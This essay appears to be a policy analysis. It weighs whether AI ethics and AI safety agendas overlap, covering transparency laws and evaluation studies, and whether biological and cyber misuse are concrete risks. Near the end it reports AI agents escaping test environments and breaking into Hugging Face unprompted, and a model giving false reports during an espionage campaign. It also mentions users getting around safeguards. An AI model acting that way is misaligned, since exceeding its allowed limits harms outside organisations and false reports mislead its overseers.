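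Mowshowitz's claim also depends on which present harm he means. Bias and discrimination divide the parties, and linking frontier safety to them may well have lost it Republican votes. Child safety, by contrast, has drawn conservative groups into the same coalition as the Center for AI Safety. In his December 2025 order, Trump attacked Colorado's law but told officials to exempt state child safety laws from the federal pre-emption proposal they were to draft.

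## Do evaluations and transparency rules serve both agendas?

Consumer groups and safety groups could sign the same letter to the Senate in September 2026 partly because both wanted developers to test their models, let outsiders check the results and tell the public what they found. Safety advocates often cite this overlap as evidence that their work also helps people AI is harming now.

The reply makes three claims. The first is that a tool such as a published test report can help people investigating either biased hiring or biological weapons. The second is that an institution using such tools can work on both problems, and the third is that existing laws and institutions already do. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the other two. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the third.

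### Four shared tools

Model documentation began in AI ethics. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and six colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model. The card would list the model's intended and unsuitable uses, describe the test data and give separate results for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor results for a smaller group. For example, if a face recognition program is right for 98% of a majority group and 83% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, it is right for 95% of people overall.

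Companies adopted the model card format and widened it into "system cards", which describe a whole product and its safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 covered stereotypes and privacy as well as weapons, hacking and an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Two of the best-known AI ethics critics, Gebru and Raji, therefore helped invent the document in which companies now publish their tests for catastrophic risk. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that model and system cards have become fairly standard. Similar templates for describing training data have not, probably because developers fear exposing unlawful uses of data.

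Independent testers need permission to probe a model as well as a published card. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, and companies can suspend researchers who try. A researcher who submits thousands of near-identical CVs to look for bias may resemble an abuser, and so may one who tests whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list an open letter asking for a safe harbour among their examples of collaboration between the two camps.

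Under incident reporting rules, a developer that notices its model has caused harm decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident and, if it does, files a report by a deadline. Officials can then look for patterns across companies. The procedure would be the same whether a model attacked a hospital's computers or leaked patients' records, but officials will learn only about events that fit the definition.

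Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing workers who give the authorities evidence the company would rather keep quiet. It could protect an engineer who reports a biased model as easily as one who reports a dangerous model, if lawmakers write it to cover both.

### One disclosure and two investigators

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a "transparency report" when they release a new frontier model, according to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Suppose a civil rights lawyer suspects bias in commercial software that uses such a model to rank job applicants, and a biosecurity analyst wants to know whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

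| What the developer must publish | Value to the civil rights lawyer | Value to the biosecurity analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and types of output | Shows whether the model was available when her clients applied | Shows which version to test |
| Intended uses and restrictions on use | Shows whether the employer broke the developer's rules, such as a ban on fully automated hiring | Little, since criminals ignore such rules |
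| A way to contact the developer | Somewhere to send questions | Somewhere to send questions |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results (large developers only) | None | Shows whether the developer found dangerous abilities |
| How far outsiders took part in those assessments (large developers only) | None | Helps her judge how far to trust the results |

The lawyer still lacks the most important evidence: how many applicants from each group the software rejected. That has to come from the employer's or the software company's records. Even a thorough bias test by the developer could not supply it, because the outcome depends on how the employer uses the scores. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above the higher group's average,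 50% of that group and 42% of the other get through. The ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb in American guidelines. If the employer uses the same model but interviews only those who score as high as the top 10% of the higher group, 6.9% of the lower group get through, and the ratio falls to 0.69, which fails.

The analyst needs more access to the developer's internal information. She can learn little from a summary that reports "no significant uplift" unless she knows what tasks the testers set and whether they compared people using the model with people using only a search engine. She would also want to test a version of the model without safeguards, because a criminal may find a way around them. Publishing all these details could help an attacker, and SB 53 lets developers redact their reports to protect public safety. Confidential access for a few trusted experts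 would therefore serve her better than a longer public report. The lawyer would gain much more from routine disclosure by every business that uses the model to make decisions about people.

### What the three main sets of rules require

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models.

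| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same as SB 53 | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | No revenue threshold, but simpler compliance for small firms |
| Catastrophic risks | Weapons, crimes or cyberattacks by unsupervised models, loss of control | Same as SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation |
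| Discrimination and privacy | No duty to assess | No duty to assess | Examples to consider when identifying further risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside testing | Developers disclose how far they used it | Same as SB 53 | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions |
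| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the gravest risks | No provision | Lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture |

The two American laws, SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define catastrophic risk narrowly and in the same words. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A biased screening program that denies 100,000 people a job meets none of these conditions. Fraud could qualify, but only if an unsupervised model stole more than $1 billion in one incident.

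This definition also narrows the rest of SB 53. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false claim about bias would fall under older consumer protection law. Its whistleblower section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Contractors label much of the data that AI companies use and screen disturbing content for them, so they are well placed to know about labour abuses. An employee who discovers unlawful discrimination can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

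Lawmakers also dropped provisions that the safety side wanted. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York removed audits and whistleblower protection from the final text of the act. California's audits would have done little directly to address present harms, because they would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

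Most state AI laws other than frontier laws focus on harms such as bias, discrimination and consumer deception, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A defender could reply that frontier laws can leave those harms to the other laws. But that defends a division of labour and gives up the claim that frontier laws serve both agendas.

The European rules support that claim much better. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells companies to draw on a list of examples, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy and the environment, when they identify systemic risks. It also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of such risks. According to CSET's explainer on the code, companies must always assess four risks and are expected to identify others themselves. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the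 most advanced models' capabilities, so a company could conclude that biased hiring advice is not such a risk because weaker models give it too. It could not exclude biological weapons this way, because they are among the four risks it must always assess.

The incident rules give companies less discretion. Signatories must report a serious incident within 15 days if their model led, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They therefore report unlawful discrimination and cyberattacks to the same EU office through the same procedure. However, a developer may rarely learn that an employer's use of its model broke discrimination law, and the deadline starts only when it learns this.

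The code has a separate Transparency chapter with a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission offers to providers of general-purpose models. The form covers energy use and measures to detect bias in training data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address neither subject. Regulators can request the form, and businesses that build on the model receive parts of it, but providers do not have to publish it.

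### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't evaluate, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with too little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

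Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside papers 2.64. Only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour. The gap between the averages probably exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because the researchers searched for outside papers about these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones. Outsiders who ignored a subject were therefore left out, while developers who ignored it scored zero. But 0.77 is poor on its own, since a report that mentioned every subject only vaguely would have scored higher.

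Reporting on the environment fell steeply, from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The trend in reporting on bias is less clear. Its average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each average covers between 4 and 22 models, so a few companies can change it a lot. But the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported thoroughly on bias for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its latest.

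Interviews with ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers suggest why. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject that companies avoid so they don't look bad. Neither blamed work on catastrophic risk. A company's closeness to the safety side also didn't predict its score. Anthropic, the large developer most associated with fears of catastrophe, averaged 0.51. OpenAI averaged 0.74, Google 1.30, and Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time dismissed fears of extinction, 1.18. Mistral scored lower than any of them, at 0.32.

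The safety side should worry more about one interviewee's remark that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". American frontier AI laws require companies to report only on catastrophic risk. As staff write longer sections on weapons and loss of control to comply with the laws in California and New York, they may have less time for the optional sections on bias. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, because the data end in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

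The study did not score reports on catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether such reporting displaced reporting on the seven subjects. Its exclusions do show how outside testers have specialised. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that developers carried out with the British government's institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered matters such as biosecurity. Researchers who study bias have mostly had to work without such cooperation from developers. They can run thousands of prompts through a public model, but they cannot measure how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. Only the developer has those facts, and a transparency rule could require it to disclose them.

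### Britain's institute and the new outside assessors

For a while, Britain's AI Safety Institute worked on both present harms and catastrophic risks, as ministers had promised. In early 2024 it published a case study in which a language model's career advice to young people varied with their social background.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had dropped bias from the renamed body's scope. Kyle said the body's work would not change, which suggests that bias had never been a large part of it.

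Fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse are present harms, so the renamed institute kept some of that agenda. But its remit no longer covered discrimination, the subject AI ethics critics care about most. The timing suggests that politics was the main reason. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, and the new administration in Washington was openly hostile to work on bias. Even if the reason was political, the episode weakens the claim that the two agendas complement each other. The institute had the staff and model access to test for bias, but ministers could still remove the subject with an announcement.

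In late 2026, companies began to give private assessors internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR access much like that of its own staff. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

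OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. None of the four specialises in discrimination, privacy or labour.

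Some of their methods could help with present harms. A technique that reveals which parts of a CV influence a model's answer might expose a proxy for race, even if its inventors had another purpose in mind. The arrangements also set a useful precedent, because a company that gives METR confidential information will find it harder to refuse a fairness auditor access on grounds of confidentiality. But someone would have to invite the auditor, and neither company has announced an embedded fairness assessor.

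### Systems too small to count

Many of the best-documented present harms come from systems that frontier AI laws would not cover. Rite Aid's cameras and the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles did not need a frontier model. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Training a simple statistical model to score welfare claimants on 100 facts, with 1,000 passes through a million past cases, would take fewer than 10¹² operations. That is under a hundred-trillionth of the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The revenue test would not cover police forces or welfare offices either, because it applies to AI companies with $500 million in sales.

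Europe's Safety and Security chapter has the same limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it applies to providers of the riskiest general-purpose models and "not AI systems", such as finished hiring products. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They worried that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and they urged the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced ones. That makes sense for a small office looking for catastrophic risks, but it makes the chapter even less relevant to ordinary hiring software. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems in hiring, welfare and policing, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone.

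Defenders answer that general-purpose models increasingly power such systems. A company that once trained its own program to rank CVs can now send them to a frontier model with a page of instructions. Reuel and colleagues also describe general-purpose models as increasingly central to high-stakes uses. If many employers rely on one model, its mistakes do more damage. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 170,000 if they decide independently, but 30% if they all use the same model's decision.

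This is a good reason to test frontier models for bias, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require such tests. Employers also don't need a frontier model to screen CVs. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three open language models as CV screeners and found that they favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word or part of a word in the data, so even 10 trillion words or parts of words would require only about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of the American threshold and about 4% of the European one.

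Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring large developers to report on bias too. Closing the rest requires rules based on use, which apply to software of any size that helps decide who gets a job, a benefit or a visit from the police. Colorado's discrimination law takes that approach. Use-based rules would do little for the biosecurity analyst, because a would-be attacker will not report how he uses a model.

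### How far apart are the researchers?

Shared tools are more likely to appear if safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often they do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They selected 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from more than 102,000 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keyword. Only 9.5% of these contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

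Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but some of their other results suggest a milder divide. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used both fields' keywords. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The most prolific 1% of authors carried 58% of the shortest connections between the camps, and still carried 53% with shuffled labels. A few prolific people connect most academic fields, so this concentration is weak evidence that the link between these camps is unusually fragile. The study also counts only shared authorship, so it misses people who read and use the other side's work.

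The distance between the camps is moderate and easier to explain by habit than by incompatible ideas. Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis and that the study of large language models has made their common ground more obvious. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that would require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly. Such a test could catch problems that separate tests miss. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions might also refuse harmless questions more often when they are written in one dialect than in another.

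Bristow and colleagues find agreement on causes as well as tools. In their account, people in both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and support many of the same policies. They also fear that design flaws will become harder to correct once everyone depends on the systems. But they disagree about more than how likely a catastrophe is. The safety side tends to count benefits and harms across everyone, including future generations, while the ethics side tends to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. People from the two sides could therefore support the same audit law but disagree about what the auditor should check first.

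Bristow and colleagues suggest settling such disputes by making separate teams within one institution responsible for different harms. That would stop a team working on pathogens from setting the priorities of a team working on discrimination. It would work best if a statute guaranteed each team's remit and budget. Britain's institute did not have that protection when ministers narrowed its work.

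## Are biological and cyber misuse concrete risks or speculative ones?

Critics who called catastrophic risk speculative in 2023 usually had superintelligence in mind. The safety side answered that people could use AI to make biological weapons or break into computers, and that neither danger requires superintelligence. By December 2026, spies and criminals had used AI in many real break-ins. The evidence on biology consisted of experiments, test scores and some suspicious users, and no biological attack involving AI was publicly known.

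Evidence can be more or less concrete. From the most direct to the least, it comes in five grades:

1. *Harm that has occurred.* Rite Aid's false matches belong here, as do many of the present harms that AI ethics critics study.
2. *Attempts.* Someone tried to cause harm with AI but failed, or somebody else stopped them. Intent is often hard to prove.
3. *Measured uplift in realistic tasks.* Researchers compare people who have AI with people who don't, on work similar to an attacker's.
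4. *Test scores.* A model answers biology questions or solves hacking exercises.
5. *Inference from trends.* Someone reasons from past progress to what later models will make possible.

The grades are based on how directly the evidence bears on harm, not on how bad the harm would be. Nuclear war between superpowers has never happened, yet few people dismiss it as speculative. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (late 2023), Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, similarly argued that data on possible catastrophes is limited because they haven't happened yet, and that this doesn't make the worry unfounded. He is right, but weak evidence also allows very different estimates of the probability.

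### Biology in 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. He described this as an extrapolation from current systems, so the claim belongs in the lowest grade.

Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy had suggested that chatbots could greatly speed up the development of biological weapons. Deborah Raji was unimpressed by the research available at the time, and told Politico that the information was "stuff that you can literally Google". Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk. They spoke anonymously because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organisations, so public statements may have understated how many specialists had doubts.

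Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks, even at the expense of other topics, to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. It also said it had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund.

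Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported a RAND Corporation test of the biological threat in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios and had seven weeks to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from summer 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology and the operation would work.

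The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. RAND had accepted about $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. If that funding biased RAND toward finding catastrophic risk, as critics suspect, this result is more credible because it goes against the bias.

The exercise was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, though even that gain would have left the average plan badly flawed. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards. A separate team skilled at getting around safeguards earned the highest score, but it relied mostly on scientific papers, and fewer experts scored its plan.

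Participants only planned attacks and did no laboratory work, which would probably have been harder. Terrorists have rarely carried out biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

OpenAI ran its own study of GPT-4, in which 100 participants each searched for the information needed in a single scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) noted that the result would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics disputed. He thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, since they had tested planning and information gathering but not the ability to make a weapon. He wrote that, as of March 2024, nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI.

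### Better scores and stronger safeguards in 2025

A year later, models were doing much better on tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, participants answer practical questions about problems in virus laboratories by identifying every correct statement in a list. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models or colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher identified that model as OpenAI's o3 and said it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

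This is strong evidence about the model, but it counts only as a test score on the scale of evidence. An expert troubleshooting an experiment can inspect the equipment and repeat a failed step, while someone answering a written question only has to recognise the right answer.

Companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 without claiming that a danger was proven. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections designed for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Separate programs screened questions and answers for dangerous material, and the company paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

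In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as a "High" biological and chemical risk (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do so. By 2026 it was applying the same label, for both biology and cybersecurity, to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in its Instant series to receive it.

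AI companies may benefit if people believe that their products are powerful enough to be dangerous, as *Nature*'s editors suggested in 2023. But strong safeguards have a commercial cost because they sometimes refuse legitimate scientists. The companies' decisions to use them anyway suggest that they took the risk seriously, but because they were acting under uncertainty, those decisions don't show how much the models would help an attacker.

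### Novices with and without AI

Two studies published in February 2026 directly measured how much AI improves people's performance. In one, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Ten participants had no science or technology background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Some tasks took up to 13 hours.

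*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether AI helps novices do biology work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were switched off. Over eight weeks, all participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no scientific instruction.

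| Study | Models | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from summer 2023 | 12 teams of three | Plan an attack | 3.30 out of 9 with AI, 3.52 without |
| OpenAI, described by Walsh | GPT-4 | 100 people | Find information for one scenario | Small gain; significance disputed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
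| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025, from three companies | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the main sequence with AI, 6.6% without |

The computer study found a large gain in accuracy with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 times), and novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to use them well. The study is best placed between measured uplift and test scores because it compared people with and without AI, but mostly on test questions.

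The laboratory trial is the more realistic of the two, and its main result was negative. Four people completed the main sequence with AI and five without it. With so few completions, the trial would probably not have found a significant difference even if AI had doubled the completion rate.

Other results slightly favoured AI. People who had it got further on average, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

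Models of the same generation made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but probably less than three times as successful in a laboratory. In July 2023, Amodei had warned that AI could supply everything a novice lacked within two to three years. The trial took place about two years after that warning and found no sign that AI had yet done so.

One explanation is that novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes from doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records for SecureBio and RAND and found another, which is that many novices used the wrong materials. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials for one task, and only 12 of them completed it. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had followed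 an approach that could have worked, and counting only them raises the completion rate from 21% to 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. The 2025 trial is therefore a poorer guide to current models. But people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory, so better advice would not necessarily have doubled the success rate.

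In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their judgment is informed by experience, but it is still an inference about what an attacker could do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly run specialised design software, which makes the software usable by more people and lets experts test far more designs, an effect that trials of novices cannot measure.

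### Suspicious research in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five biological research projects, three on viruses and two on toxins, that Anthropic thought could support weapons development. The users were working scientists who had evaded the company's regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

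The amount of help also varied. In one case, safeguards confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help mostly clerical. Another user had a much newer model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The operators of a third project's platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quoted him calling them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes beyond Anthropic's evidence. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity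 linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The five cases are therefore possible attempts. The same account describes a clearer attempt involving conventional weapons, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and then asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

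In these cases, Anthropic found trained scientists, some with state support, who already had knowledge and laboratories. The usual worry in 2023 was that a terrorist with little training would gain an expert's knowledge. AI might still save trained scientists a lot of time, but a trial comparing beginners cannot measure how much. Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its newest ones.

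Many scientists are still not alarmed. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few think current safeguards are sufficient.

### Cyberattacks with AI

The evidence on cyber misuse grew much faster than the evidence on biological misuse. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to four governments had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and simple programming. OpenAI judged that its models added little to what attackers could already do with existing tools.

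In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The model's reports were sometimes false, such as when they listed stolen passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had not published technical evidence that others could check.

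Even so, the successful intrusions were actual harms. The model's share of the work is much less certain because the figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every type of attacker it investigated used similar methods. In the most serious espionage case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. The group took emails from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft had described some of the same methods in July, so part of this account does not depend on Anthropic alone.

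Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another suspected affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

People whose identity records or card details are stolen lose privacy and may become victims of fraud. Those are present harms, so cyber misuse concerns both sides. The cases are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk because none involved mass death or comparable damage. Thefts of records don't by themselves show that an attack could cut off a country's electricity for weeks.

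These cyber campaigns are also weaker evidence of uplift than of harm. Anthropic believes that some of them would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it had no comparison group of attackers without AI. ShinyHunters was stealing enormous amounts of data before capable AI agents existed. In biology, a randomised trial has tested uplift, but there is no known AI-assisted attack.

Developers have responded in part by restricting what models learn. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, undoing only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

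A lower score does not measure how many attacks the change will prevent. But Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so people can run it on their own computers, where the company cannot monitor its use. Knowledge the model has not learned is harder to misuse than knowledge blocked only by a removable filter.

The newest development concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the companies had found weaknesses and told the US government about them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This is better evidence of capability than an exercise with a known answer,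 but the companies did not report that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

### Misuse is not loss of control

Anthropic has reported that spies used AI to steal records. The case shows that people can misuse AI and that safeguards can fail. The spies had at least rough control of the model, though, so the case does not show that a model would pursue its own goals or resist correction. Someone could accept the whole report and still doubt that people will ever lose control of AI.

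The incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments are more relevant. No outside attacker directed OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving describes the break-in as a coordinated, multi-day operation by several agents. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped with an independent investigation.

The break-in is top-grade evidence for one part of the argument about control, because AI agents harmed an outside organisation without anyone asking them to. But a model can do that because it pursues an assigned task too aggressively, and a break-in lasting a few days is far from a system that nobody can stop. The claim that humanity could permanently lose control still depends heavily on inference from trends, and evidence about pathogens does almost nothing to support it.

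### Can a risk be both concrete and neglected?

The reply that these threats are concrete weakens the safety side's argument that they are neglected, because governments and companies already work on them. Governments have spied on one another's computers for decades and have agencies to defend against it. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had a budget of about $3 billion, several times what the main safety funders together gave in 2025. Companies around the world now spend roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Biological weapons receive less attention, but an international treaty, national laboratory rules and military research programmes address them.

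If AI mainly helps criminals do familiar things faster, existing institutions are an obvious place to deal with it. A donor would then need a reason to fund a new group rather than the people who already defend hospitals' computers. A senator could leave the matter to the intelligence committee and spend the time on software used in hiring.

The safety side's best answer is that these institutions lacked authority over AI models in 2023, so a field with billions of dollars in funding could still have an important gap. Philanthropic funding for biosecurity was also fairly small. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to it in 2024, less than a fifth of its commitments to AI safety.

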